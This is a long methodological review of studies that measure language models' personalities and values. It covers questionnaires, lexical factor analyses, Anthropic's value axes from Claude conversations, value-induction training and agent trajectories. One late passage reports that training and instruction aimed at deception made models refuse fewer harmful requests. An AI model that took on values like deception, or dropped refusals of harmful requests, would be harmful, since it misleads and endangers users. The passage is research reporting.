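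A high alpha means that the items rank the models in much the same order, but it doesn't show why. If training has taught a model to describe itself as careful, the model will agree with every statement about being careful and reject every statement about being careless. The scale will then be highly consistent whether or not the model is careful with users. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help, because the same training shapes the answers each time. In Contreras's data, the scores from the two halves of the runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. People's answers vary with mood and memory, which a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't carry over.

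The self-report scores barely change from one set of runs to the next, so random error in the questionnaire cannot account for the low correlation. If the scores had been mostly noise, they could not have correlated with anything, and a result of 0.09 would have been uninformative. On most of these factors, the scores are stable but have little to do with how people rate the models' replies.

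## Dimensions drawn from vocabularies of traits and values

A questionnaire covers only the traits its writer thought of, but a language has words for many more. According to the lexical hypothesis behind the Big Five, important differences between people have their own words. If the same is true of models, then collecting those words and finding which ones tend to describe the same models should reveal the main dimensions along which models differ.

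The historical explanation for the hypothesis is that people have described one another for thousands of years and coined words for the differences they needed to talk about. That explanation doesn't extend to chatbots, which are only a few years old and learned their vocabulary from text about people. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) instead argue that models get their values from text, so the values that matter most in models should also take the form of single words. This claim is about the effects of training, so the history of English isn't evidence for or against it.

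Ye and colleagues describe four steps in a lexical study of human values. Researchers gather value words, mostly from dictionaries, and remove synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people know. They have people rate themselves or others on the remaining words, and use PCA or factor analysis to find the dimensions. A language model can do the gathering, filtering and rating. The words can then come from what models write, and a scoring model can rate more replies than any team could read. But the scoring model also learned from human text, so the associations between values that it learned there can affect its ratings.

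### ValueLex

Biedma and colleagues' method, ValueLex, prompts models for words that describe their values. The researchers ran more than 30 models at various randomness settings and counted each combination of model and setting as a respondent, for a total of 525. The respondents completed prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are". Their answers contained 43,884 words but only 197 different value terms. Factor analysis grouped the terms that tended to occur together, a clustering algorithm regrouped them by meaning, and GPT-4 named the groups.

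The three resulting dimensions were Competence (accuracy, efficiency), Character (empathy, kindness) and Integrity (fairness, transparency). *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models' values, has since adopted them. However, the regrouping by meaning used no information about the models. For example, "accuracy" and "completeness" are close in meaning even if the models that list one don't list the other.

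Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. These models produced 564 different terms, and the resulting dimensions resembled Schwartz's, which oppose change to conservation and concern for others to self-enhancement. A pretrained LLaMA model listed family, happiness, money and faith, while Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, listed confidentiality, competence and integrity. Biedma and colleagues conclude that pretrained models capture more human values. A simpler explanation is that a pretrained model continues the list as a human writer would, while an instruction-tuned model describes itself as an assistant.

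Ye and colleagues criticize ValueLex for relying on direct questions, which they argue invite approved answers and miss some values. They found no close match in its vocabulary for three of Schwartz's ten values (achievement, self-direction and hedonism). They also doubt that changing a model's randomness setting creates a separate respondent, and they note that nobody had tested the three dimensions for reliability or validity.

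Ye and colleagues' most serious criticism of ValueLex is about how it correlates values. ValueLex treats two values as related if their words often appear in the same answers. Ye and colleagues matched each word to the nearest Schwartz value and found that the resulting pattern mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle, where neighboring values go together and opposite ones conflict. That is weak evidence against ValueLex, because a value system unique to models would contradict the circle too. A better reason for doubt is that people and models may avoid repeating themselves when they write lists. A model that has written "fairness" may leave out "justice", so two closely related values could rarely appear together.

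### The generative psycho-lexical approach

Ye and colleagues instead take value words mainly from ordinary replies. They combined four collections of model output, including answers to requests for advice, replies from a safety dataset and ValueLex's word lists. One model broke the replies into short statements that each express a value. Kaleido, a model built to identify human values, rights and duties, then named the values behind each statement. Across all four sources, this produced 127,407 labels and 1,183 different values. ValueLex supplied 745 different terms, more than any other source.

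When two values overlapped heavily in wording or meaning, a program then kept only the more frequent one, on the reasoning that frequent values matter more. This left 123 values. To check coverage, Ye and colleagues labeled 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 of the 123 values in each. They take this as evidence that the vocabulary is comprehensive, but it may also mean that the labeling is too loose, since few conversations can involve 48 different values.

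To score the models, another model first wrote a question for each of the 123 values, phrased as a user asking for advice about a dilemma. Ye and colleagues put these questions to all 693 combinations of their 33 models and 21 prompts. A separate model, ValueLlama, then labeled which values each of the roughly 85,000 replies supported or opposed. Its labels match those of psychologists about 90 percent of the time.

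This avoids asking models to describe themselves, but the scores describe the values a model recommends to users. Ye and colleagues give advice to consider how enjoyable life in a new city would be as an example of hedonism. A model can give that advice without valuing pleasure for itself.

PCA on the scores suggested five or six components. Ye and colleagues kept five because these were reliable. They also dropped about 30 of the 123 values to make the loadings clearer and the factors more reliable.

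| Factor | Values with high loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 |
| Risk-Taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure; stability (negative) | 0.919 |
| Rule-Following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 |
| Self-Competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.722 |

The name "Social Responsibility" is narrower than the factor, which covers more than 40 values, including accuracy, knowledge and professionalism. The factor might equally reflect general approval. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to find such a factor in trait words, a general axis of socially desirable traits that correlated 0.86 with the general factor from the original research.

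### How the prompts may have produced the factors

Nineteen of the 21 prompts came from Schwartz's values. One had the model answer as an assistant that "desires obeying all rules and laws", and others described a desire for an exciting life, for success or for justice for everyone. The other two were a prompt about animal welfare and the default "You are a helpful assistant".

To see how such prompts can produce factors, write the score of model m under prompt p on some value as

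x = μ + a + b + e

where μ is the overall average, a is the effect of the model, b is the effect of the prompt and e is everything else. Suppose all 33 models were identical, so that a is always zero. The prompt about an exciting life would still raise the scores for adventure, boldness and thrill-seeking together, and the prompt about rules would still raise order and law-abiding behavior. PCA would find a risk-taking axis and a rule-following axis in a table where no model differs from any other.

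Four of the five factors have an obvious counterpart among the prompts. They also correlate with the matching Schwartz values, for example Self-Competence with achievement (0.66) and Social Responsibility with benevolence (0.65). Ye and colleagues see these correlations as evidence that models partly share the human value system, but the prompts could have produced them. Rationality, the fifth factor, is the most interesting because no prompt called for it. Its correlation with every Schwartz value is below 0.5.

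Ye and colleagues could check this with their existing data by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores, averaging over prompts for each model, and running PCA on the resulting 33 rows. Thirty-three rows are too few to determine the structure of 123 values, but the check would show whether anything like the five factors separates the models.

### The comparison with Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues ran three tests of their system against Schwartz's. In a confirmatory factor analysis, their five factors had a CFI of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad values and 0.23 for his ten narrower ones, all well below the usual standard of 0.90. On RMSEA, where lower is better, the new system did worst, at 0.12 compared with 0.10 and 0.11. The new system had an advantage in this test because Ye and colleagues built it on half of the measurements and tested it on the other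 half, which came from the same models and prompts. For Schwartz's system, an embedding model instead assigned each of the 123 values to the Schwartz value closest in meaning.

In the safety test, the five factors predicted which of two models was safer with 87 percent accuracy (±9), compared with 81 percent (±15) and 74 percent (±16) for the two versions of Schwartz's values, but these ranges overlap. The value scores also came from replies to prompts in the same benchmark that supplied the safety scores. A model that helps with a dangerous request will look both risk-taking and unsafe, so the test doesn't show that the factors predict behavior elsewhere.

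In the remaining test, Ye and colleagues trained a model toward target values expressed in each system's terms. Training with the five factors gave a slightly better harmlessness score than training with Schwartz's system (−1.26 against −1.40) and almost the same helpfulness score (2.16 against 2.13). Overall, the new system describes these data somewhat better than Schwartz's does, but still fits them poorly.

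Ye and colleagues also measured the values of 17 models on two different sets of questions. They found that each model's two profiles correlated 0.87 on average, and they take this as evidence of a stable structure. But if all the models have similar profiles, one model's scores would correlate almost as well with another model's. The 0.87 would show that the factors can tell models apart only if it were clearly higher than the correlation between different models.

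### Studies that find human structure again

Other researchers have started from words for personality traits instead of values, and some of them have found the human dimensions again. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave models such as Llama 3.1 a personal story and asked for one adjective to describe its author. They recorded the probability of each of 100 adjectives that Goldberg had selected as markers of the Big Five. This gave a table X with 208 stories as rows and 100 adjectives as columns, containing the logarithms of the probabilities. After subtracting each adjective's average, they applied singular value decomposition, which splits a table into

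X = UΣVᵀ

V contains the adjectives' loadings, U the stories' positions on each axis, and Σ the size of each axis. On a centered table, this decomposition is the same as PCA without rescaling the features. The first five axes accounted for 74.3 percent of the variance, with a sharp drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched these five axes to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

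The individual loadings fit the trait labels less well. The adjective with the highest loading on the "extraversion" axis is "careless", and "disorganized" comes third. On the "openness" axis, "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" have the highest loadings, while "creative" and "imaginative" are at the other end with words such as "daring" and "energetic". Rotation might have separated the traits better, but Suh and colleagues interpreted the unrotated axes.

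A more serious problem is that the stories already contained the Big Five. GPT-4 wrote each story about a character who was assigned a high or low level of each of the five traits. If each trait changes the adjectives' probabilities by a fixed amount, then apart from noise the table is the product of a 208-by-5 table of assigned traits and a 5-by-100 table of their effects, so it has at most five axes. The drop after the fifth axis therefore shows that Llama can detect the traits GPT-4 wrote into the stories. Five axes in stories that real people wrote without assigned traits would be much stronger evidence.

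*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 77 million ratings that volunteers had given fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. Two scales were close if the characters who scored high on one also scored high on the other. To measure how close the same scales are inside a model, Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-7B play characters from each end of a scale in a series of situations. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) and subtracted the average for one end from the average for the other. This gave a direction for each of 385 scales, and they correlated every direction with every other.

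The human and model correlations agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.765 across 73,920 pairs of scales and 0.708 when Geng and colleagues left out pairs of near-synonyms. The largest component of the model's directions accounted for 37 percent of the variance and separated competent from incompetent. The second largest accounted for 22 percent and separated warm from cold. Psychologists found similar axes in people's impressions of others in the 1960s.

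Some of the agreement, but not most of it, may come from the characters' names. To elicit a trait, the prompts used the characters whom people had rated highest on it, so traits that people see as related would often have shared characters. In a comparison on 220 scales, removing the names lowered the agreement from 0.775 to 0.635.

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeated the 2004 lexical study behind the HEXACO model. They replaced its 310 human participants with 310 characters, whose biographies GPT-4 wrote for occupations matched to census figures. GPT-4 then rated itself as each character on more than 1,700 adjectives. All the characters gave the same answer for "sadistic", "murderous" and five other words, so Mercer and colleagues had to drop those words.

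The eigenvalues suggested five factors, but five matched the human dimensions poorly. Six matched better and included Dishonesty, Introversion and Disagreeableness, each with an alpha above 0.9. The other three had negative alphas, which can happen when a scale mixes opposite adjectives without reversing their scores. Factors resembling emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only in the seven-factor solution. Mercer and colleagues had decided beforehand that success meant recovering four human dimensions, and this influenced how many factors they considered. A method that starts from 1,700 words can still bring in the human framework when the researcher chooses the number of factors.

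### Whether the words describe models or people

The studies that recover human dimensions all show that models have learned which traits tend to go together in people. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by giving models the Big Five answers of 816 people and having them answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The correlations between the questionnaires closely followed the human pattern. The patterns a model has learned about people don't necessarily describe its own personality, just as a novelist's knowledge of people doesn't describe the novelist's.

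Personality structure also appears where there is no behavior to describe. *Embedded Personalities* (Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2025) studied the Big Five through word embeddings, which represent each word by numbers based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings don't answer users, so any trait structure in them must come from language. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) presented a way to study personality in language by using language models to measure how similar trait adjectives are. It found a structure much like that of human ratings, though neuroticism and openness emerged only weakly. The structure stayed much the same with a different language model, as we would expect if it comes from the text that all models learn from.

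Geng and colleagues agree that the structure is latent in language, and they expect other models to have the same axes. Models could still have different positions on shared axes, but a map of how traits relate doesn't show where each model falls, or whether models differ in warmth at all.

The rows of each study's table determine which question its factors can answer.

| Study | Rows | What differs between rows |
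|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | 525 respondents | Model and randomness setting |
| Ye and colleagues | 693 test subjects | Model and assigned values |
| Suh and colleagues | 208 stories | Personality assigned to the author |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 trait scales | Meaning of the traits, within one model |
| Mercer and colleagues | 310 characters | Biography, within one model |
| Müller and Sütterlin | 400 interviews | Model and course of the interview |

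The interview study, *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* (Müller and Sütterlin, 2025), is the closest of these to a lexical study of models' behavior. Müller and Sütterlin held 400 interview-like conversations with various models and rated the models' behavior on common trait adjectives. They found five factors, which they named Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness, and concluded that models and people have different personality traits.

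These factors differ from the Big Five, which is some evidence that they reflect the models. If the ratings had only reproduced which words go together in English, the usual five factors should have appeared. But the factors could also differ because chatbots are unusually polite, so some traits vary little and their correlations are weaker. Each row is an interview, so the factors reflect differences between conversations with the same model as well as differences between models.

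A better test would use many models and average the ratings for each one. The researcher could then compare how adjectives correlate across models with a language model's estimates of how similar the adjectives are in meaning. If the two nearly match, the ratings may contain little beyond the meanings of the words. Pairs of adjectives that are close in meaning but whose ratings are uncorrelated across models would be evidence of structure specific to models.

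A rater who has just called a model "kind" is likely to call it "warm" without looking for further evidence. Different raters could therefore judge each adjective, using different replies from the same model. If kindness and warmth still correlated across models, the correlation could not come from a single rater's overall impression. Zhao and colleagues avoided adjective ratings by counting behaviors, and they found a split between politeness and positive emotion that the meanings of the words would not predict.

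## Values extracted from real conversations

The lexical studies asked models questions that researchers had prepared, but in conversations on Claude's website, users choose the topics. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values in 700,000 of these conversations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* turned those values into a checklist, applied it to 309,815 newer conversations and reduced the results to four axes.

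### From conversations to a vocabulary

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the assistant in 91 percent of them. A question about the capital of France gives an assistant little chance to express values, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each conversation from 1 (purely objective) to 4 (purely subjective). Debugging a function is an example of level 2, planning a trip to Italy of level 3, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian of level 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 percent of the sample.

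Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of these conversations and listed the values in the assistant's messages, in one to four words each. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration (one about what is good or ought to happen) that appears to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match its description, advice to reshape the role would count as "personal agency", and advice to treat it as a chance to learn would count as "professional growth". The model listed an average of four values per conversation and found none in only 1.4 percent of conversations.

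The definition covers what Claude writes, not what it may want. Anthropic makes the same caveat in the later study, where it denies implying "that Claude intrinsically holds values" (quoted in Tran, 2026, *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*).

The definition is also very wide. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user wants shorter product titles for a shop that sells artificial food. The conversation passed the filter as subjective, and the model listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as values. A second prompt, for only the values that the assistant had stated outright, returned "none". Many of the labels therefore describe competent work rather than moral priorities. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out ordinary helpfulness, but decided that this would give an incomplete picture of a system designed to help.

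The prompt's wording also matters, because the first instruction is to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values. Huang and colleagues report that when the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 percent of supportive exchanges and 1.2 percent of exchanges where it strongly resisted the user. Claude may well mirror its users, but the instruction could inflate the first figure.

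Values are harder to attribute to Claude when it writes text on request. If a user asks for a prayer, the model extracting values may list "religious devotion". Huang and colleagues argue that this value guides the text, and that Claude's willingness to write it implies some acceptance, since Claude refuses requests it strongly disagrees with. They concede that accommodating a request is different from endorsing its content.

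Huang and colleagues turned the 3,307 values into embeddings and grouped those with similar meanings using k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points. Claude 3.5 Haiku then proposed broader categories and merged duplicates. Repeating this produced levels of 266, 26 and 5 groups. The researchers had specified the five in advance. They reviewed every group by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that seemed unclear or inaccurate.

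The five top-level categories are practical values (31.4 percent of all mentions), epistemic values (knowledge and reasoning, 22.2 percent), social values (21.4 percent), protective values (13.9 percent) and personal values (11.1 percent). The procedure sorted words only by meaning, as ValueLex's regrouping did, so these categories are not dimensions.

### What the human checks covered

For privacy reasons, nobody read the sampled conversations, so six annotators checked the method on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the extracted values in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8 percent). In a check of 90 conversations, the subjectivity filter correctly classified 97.8 percent as objective or subjective and assigned the exact level of subjectivity to 94.4 percent.

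The 98.8 percent acceptance rate is less impressive than it looks because the annotators saw the model's list and reasoning when they judged whether the list covered the values they would have thought of. An annotator who would have written "patience" might accept "thoroughness" after seeing it in the list. Huang and colleagues chose this method because two people rarely produce identical open-ended lists, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between annotators. Acceptance was lower, at 90.0 percent, when the model had to choose from seven labels for how Claude responded to the user's values. The annotators found it hard to distinguish mild from strong support because an assistant is enthusiastic by default.

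### Common values and values tied to a subject

Claude expressed a few service values far more often than most others. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the subjective conversations, professionalism in 22.9, transparency in 17.4, clarity in 16.6 and thoroughness in 14.3. These five make up nearly 24 percent of all mentions, while three quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time. Users' values were more evenly spread, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 percent of conversations. However, the two sets aren't directly comparable, because the model counted users' values only when they stated them explicitly, but it also inferred Claude's values from its choices.

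Many of the less common values depend on the subject. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if value and task were unrelated, and expressed the difference in standard units. Differences above 4.33 were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. "Historical accuracy" reached 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events. "Healthy boundaries" was most typical of relationship advice, and "human agency" of conversations about technology ethics.

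Huang and colleagues also compared their list of 3,307 values with Schwartz's values and the 36 values of the psychologist Milton Rokeach, and found an equivalent for every value in both. For example, they matched Schwartz's "stimulation" to "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". This is a weak test, since a list that long is very likely to contain matches for a few dozen broad values. The proportions are more informative. Practical and epistemic values account for over half of Claude's mentions, but few of the human frameworks they examined include anything like "logical coherence". They attribute this to Claude's work as an assistant on cognitive tasks. They also point out that Schwartz defines values as transcending particular situations, and that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness were the most stable values across Claude's tasks.

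### From the vocabulary to four axes

The 2025 data were poorly suited to finding axes because Anthropic's privacy tool returned totals for groups of conversations and could normally relate only two kinds of information at a time, such as Claude's values and the task. Open-ended lists also have a drawback that affected ValueLex, which is that a model can hold a value even if no word for it appears in the list.

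The 2026 study solves the second problem with a checklist. Researchers grouped the vocabulary by hand into 339 broader values, and a Claude model marked each as present or absent in every conversation. But this turns a vocabulary found bottom-up into a fixed list for the next study. The vocabulary comes from Claude models in use in early 2025, so if Opus 4.7 expresses a value that those models never did, the checklist has no entry for it.

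The new sample also covers only subjective tasks. Anthropic drew roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site. English therefore has the same weight as any other language, and the axes describe this even mixture rather than typical use.

Values depend so much on the subject that raw labels would mostly separate relationship advice from business plans. Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. These controls can also remove part of Claude's own effect, for example when Claude's encouraging tone leads a user to write more warmly in later messages and the analysis controls for that warmth.

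Anthropic calls the last step dimensionality reduction, a general term for methods such as PCA, and gives the details in an appendix. The table lists the values that contribute most to each end of the four axes.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | Responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
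| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | Rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | Brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
| Candor vs. Execution | Intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

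Depth vs. Brevity is largely about how much Claude writes, and it could become an axis of values only because the wide definition of a value includes brevity. Transparency helps define both the Rigor and Candor ends. Accommodation and respect for preferences help define both Deference and Brevity, so the Brevity end might equally be called compliance.

How finely the hand grouping divides a concept also affects how important its axis looks. The grouping kept warmth, positivity, positive framing and encouragement as four separate values, although a labeling model that marks one will probably mark the others because the words mean nearly the same thing. If the four columns correlate 0.3 with one another, PCA can form an axis from them, after rescaling, with a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. A single merged column would have contributed a variance of 1.

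### How much the axes leave out

Anthropic reports that the four axes capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* specifies that this is 15 percent of the variation left after the controls. Zhao and colleagues obtained a higher figure, 70 to 80 percent, from agent records, but they averaged over many runs of each model and dropped unstable features first. In Anthropic's table, each row is one conversation and each cell starts as a yes or no, so much of the variation is particular to a single conversation or comes from labeling error.

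A better comparison for the four axes' 15 percent is a table with no structure. If the 339 values were unrelated and had equal variance, any four axes would hold 4/339 of the variation, or 1.2 percent. Fifteen percent is substantial by comparison, and chance can't explain it. With 309,815 rows, the largest eigenvalue in random data would be about 1.07, while the eigenvalues of four axes holding 15 percent would average nearly 13.

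The same calculation suggests that four is not a natural limit. In a sample this large, parallel analysis would probably keep many more axes, because even slight correlations between values can be distinguished from chance. Stopping at four makes the result easy to read, but those axes leave out 85 percent of the remaining variation, some of which may well be systematic.

### Small averages that are easy to detect

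Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations. The table gives these averages in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 Deference | 0.09 Deference | 0.24 Caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 Warmth | 0.10 Rigor | about 0.07 Rigor |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 Brevity | 0.08 Brevity | 0.23 Depth |

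Anthropic's model profiles do not list the 0.07, but it can be inferred from the other figures, because the sample has equal numbers of conversations from each model and the three averages on an axis must therefore add up to about zero. By these figures, Opus 4.6 leans most toward Rigor, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that does.

Every average is within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean. Anthropic correctly calls the differences small but detectable. They are detectable because each model's average comes from about 103,000 conversations, which gives a standard error of 1/√103,000, or 0.003 standard deviations. Even an average of 0.08 is therefore more than 25 standard errors from zero. If some users had several conversations, the true error would be somewhat larger, though hardly enough to matter.

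Opus 4.7 scores 0.38 standard deviations closer to the caution end of Deference vs. Caution than Sonnet 4.6. If scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If we instead compare averages over 100 conversations with each model, Opus 4.7 will be more cautious over 99 percent of the time. Someone who uses both models every day could notice the difference, but someone who tries each once probably couldn't.

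The choice of model accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance on this axis, and for less on the other two in the table. Because the axes come from a table of conversations rather than model averages, the main differences between the models could lie along other axes, within the 85 percent. Finding those axes would require analyzing the averages of more than three models, since three points can differ along at most two axes.

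### Ends that can occur together

Anthropic warns that the two ends of an axis are not mutually exclusive, although the axis names suggest they are. It adds that more of one tends to go with less of the other. According to The Decoder, this holds for two of the axes, where more deference came with less caution and more warmth with less rigor. But Depth and Brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could Candor and Execution.

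An axis can contrast two groups of values that don't compete, as long as the difference between their scores varies. Suppose Claude's scores for candor and execution each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.2, so they tend to rise together slightly. The variance of candor minus execution is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is easily enough for PCA to find.

A reply that gives a finished plan and openly lists its weak points can get the same middling score on Candor vs. Execution as a reply that does neither. For the two axes whose ends can occur together, scoring each end separately would preserve this difference.

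### Differences between languages

Warmth vs. Rigor is the dimension that varies most across languages. Claude leans toward Warmth most in Hindi and Arabic and toward Rigor most in English and Russian. On Candor vs. Execution, Claude is closest to Candor in Dutch, where it owns up to its errors, and closest to Execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

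The differences between languages could come from Claude, the users or the labels. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that Claude may be following different conversational norms. But the labeling model could also label a phrase as warm when it is only standard politeness in that language. The labels are also short English terms, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may underrepresent other cultures.

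The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labels by reviewing some by hand and having 800 conversations translated into eight languages. If the labeling model is consistent across languages, a conversation and its translation should get the same labels. This is a good design because it changes the language while keeping the content fixed, but it depends on the translations preserving the tone, and results from eight languages may not hold for all 20. Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

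### A Claude model labeling Claude

Claude models did the labeling in both studies. The second study used Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models being studied. Huang and colleagues accept that this may create bias, since Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and Claude may therefore be inclined to find helpfulness. But they argue that Claude may also recognize the principles behind another Claude's answers better than an outsider would, and that they needed a model to work at scale and protect privacy. They also say that their prompts don't identify the assistant as Claude. That is true of the extraction prompt, but the prompt for the subjectivity filter names Claude.

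If Sonnet 4.6 overcounts helpfulness in every conversation, the percentages are too high, but comparisons between Claude models are unaffected. A bias that differs between models would distort those comparisons. For example, Sonnet 4.6 might detect warmth more readily in its own style than in Opus 4.7's, which would contribute to the lean toward Warmth that Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.6. Relabeling a sample with another developer's model would show whether the gaps between the three Claude models stay the same. Agreement between the two judges would not be enough to show that the labels are accurate, because LLM judges can agree with each other and still differ from people.

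Anthropic's main evidence that the axes track something real is that they match people's impressions of the models. Users have said that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff associate Opus 4.6 with brevity, and the company called Sonnet 4.6 warm, honest and prosocial in its launch post. The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check. The users' comments are more independent, and they fit Opus 4.7's clear lean toward Caution.

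The match is also imperfect. Anthropic introduces Opus 4.7 as known for rigor, but its lean toward Rigor is the smallest of the nine averages in the table. The launch description of Sonnet 4.6 included "honest", but its profile lists no lean toward Candor, the end of the axis that contains honesty. With four axes, three models and several adjectives per model, some agreement is easy to find. A stricter test would use predictions written before the analysis, or rankings by users who don't know which model they are talking to.

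### Values trained in on purpose

Another way to check the extraction is to change a model's values deliberately and see whether the labels change. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, though they were studying side effects of training. They used Huang and colleagues' extraction prompt, but with a small Mistral model instead of Claude.

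The researchers began with four public datasets in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. For each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty and deception, they selected the pairs where Mistral had found the value in only one of the two answers. They then trained eight open models, each with 8 to 13 billion parameters, to favor that answer, even if the original dataset had rejected it. Afterward, the models responded to 6,360 prompts on political issues, and Mistral listed the values in their responses. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the target value appeared, averaged over the 15 values.

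| Models | No change | Instruction to express the value | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4–1.9 | 1.2–1.9 | 5.4–10.5 | 18.7–27.4 |
| Five models already trained as assistants | 2.7–3.0 | 16.2–53.8 | 3.9–4.5 | 21.5–56.4 |

The extraction detects values that researchers deliberately introduced. But in the models already trained as assistants, which are the ones most like Claude, training alone raised the figure by less than two percentage points. Most of the increase in those models came from directly instructing them to express the value, and replies written under that instruction may show the value far more plainly than ordinary replies do.

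The test is also partly circular, since Mistral was used both to select the training examples and to score the results. A model could pass by learning phrases that raise Mistral's fairness score, even if readers would not find its answers fair. Arora and colleagues therefore had people check 100 of the selected answers for each value. Three annotators per answer chose from the target value and three alternatives. At least one annotator picked the target for about 77 percent of the answers, but for 46 percent, no value was picked by all three.

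Their check was stricter than Anthropic's because the annotators chose labels without seeing Mistral's verdict. A weaker labeling model may explain some of the drop from 98.8 percent, and the stricter procedure probably explains some too. Results also varied widely by value. Annotators confirmed violence in 99 percent of cases and deception in 97, but curiosity in 54 and empathy in 38. Arora and colleagues think people don't notice empathy because they expect it of every chatbot, and Huang's annotators had similar trouble with ordinary helpfulness. This is a concern for Warmth vs. Rigor, the axis that varies most between languages, because chatbots are encouraging and positive by default, just as they are empathetic.

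Models trained to express one value also expressed others. Those trained and instructed to be creative expressed innovation, and those aimed at justice expressed fairness. Mistral may have used two words for the same value in some of these cases, but a separate test suggests that behavior changed too. A different LLM judge, checking for specific humanlike behaviors, found more empathy and more validation of the user whichever of the 15 values the researchers had induced. So some values do change together when training targets only one of them, as we would expect if they belonged to the same behavioral dimension.

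Deception and violence appeared in under 10 percent of responses, even with both training and instruction. These two values had the fewest training examples, and in the assistant models earlier safety training seems to have outweighed both, since models aimed at deception mostly expressed transparency and accountability. Yet the same combination of training and instruction made models refuse fewer of 500 harmful requests. Their behavior had changed, but the extraction was unlikely to detect this from responses to prompts about political issues.

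## Records of agents at work and choices in set situations

A conversation shows only what a model writes to a user. The record of a model's run as an agent, called a trajectory, also shows what the model does, such as which files it opens, which commands it runs and whether it checks the result. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories that others had published, from 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Such records are useful because they show behavior directly, and Contreras and others found that models' self-descriptions are a poor guide to it.

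### From trajectories to one row per model

Zhao and colleagues left most of the trajectories out of the analysis. They removed models fine-tuned for a single purpose, runs of fewer than five steps, runs with several agents and records that contained only a result. They kept only models with runs in at least two of 12 task types, such as software engineering, customer dialogue and web browsing. They then sampled at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task type and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

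A program deleted code and file paths from the agents' text before the 107 language features were calculated. Most of these features are percentages, such as the share of an agent's words that are articles or polite words. For the 211 action features, GPT-OSS-120B read 947,383 steps, picked out up to three short quotes from each and assigned every quote to one of ten groups of actions. A program then calculated how often each group occurs, which groups occur in the same step, which group follows which, and how common each group is in the early, middle and late parts of a run.

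Comparing these numbers directly would confuse models with their working conditions. Some agents in the collection answer in a fixed format with a field named "plan", so they state plans whichever model is running. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to each feature:

y = μ + α + β + γ + e

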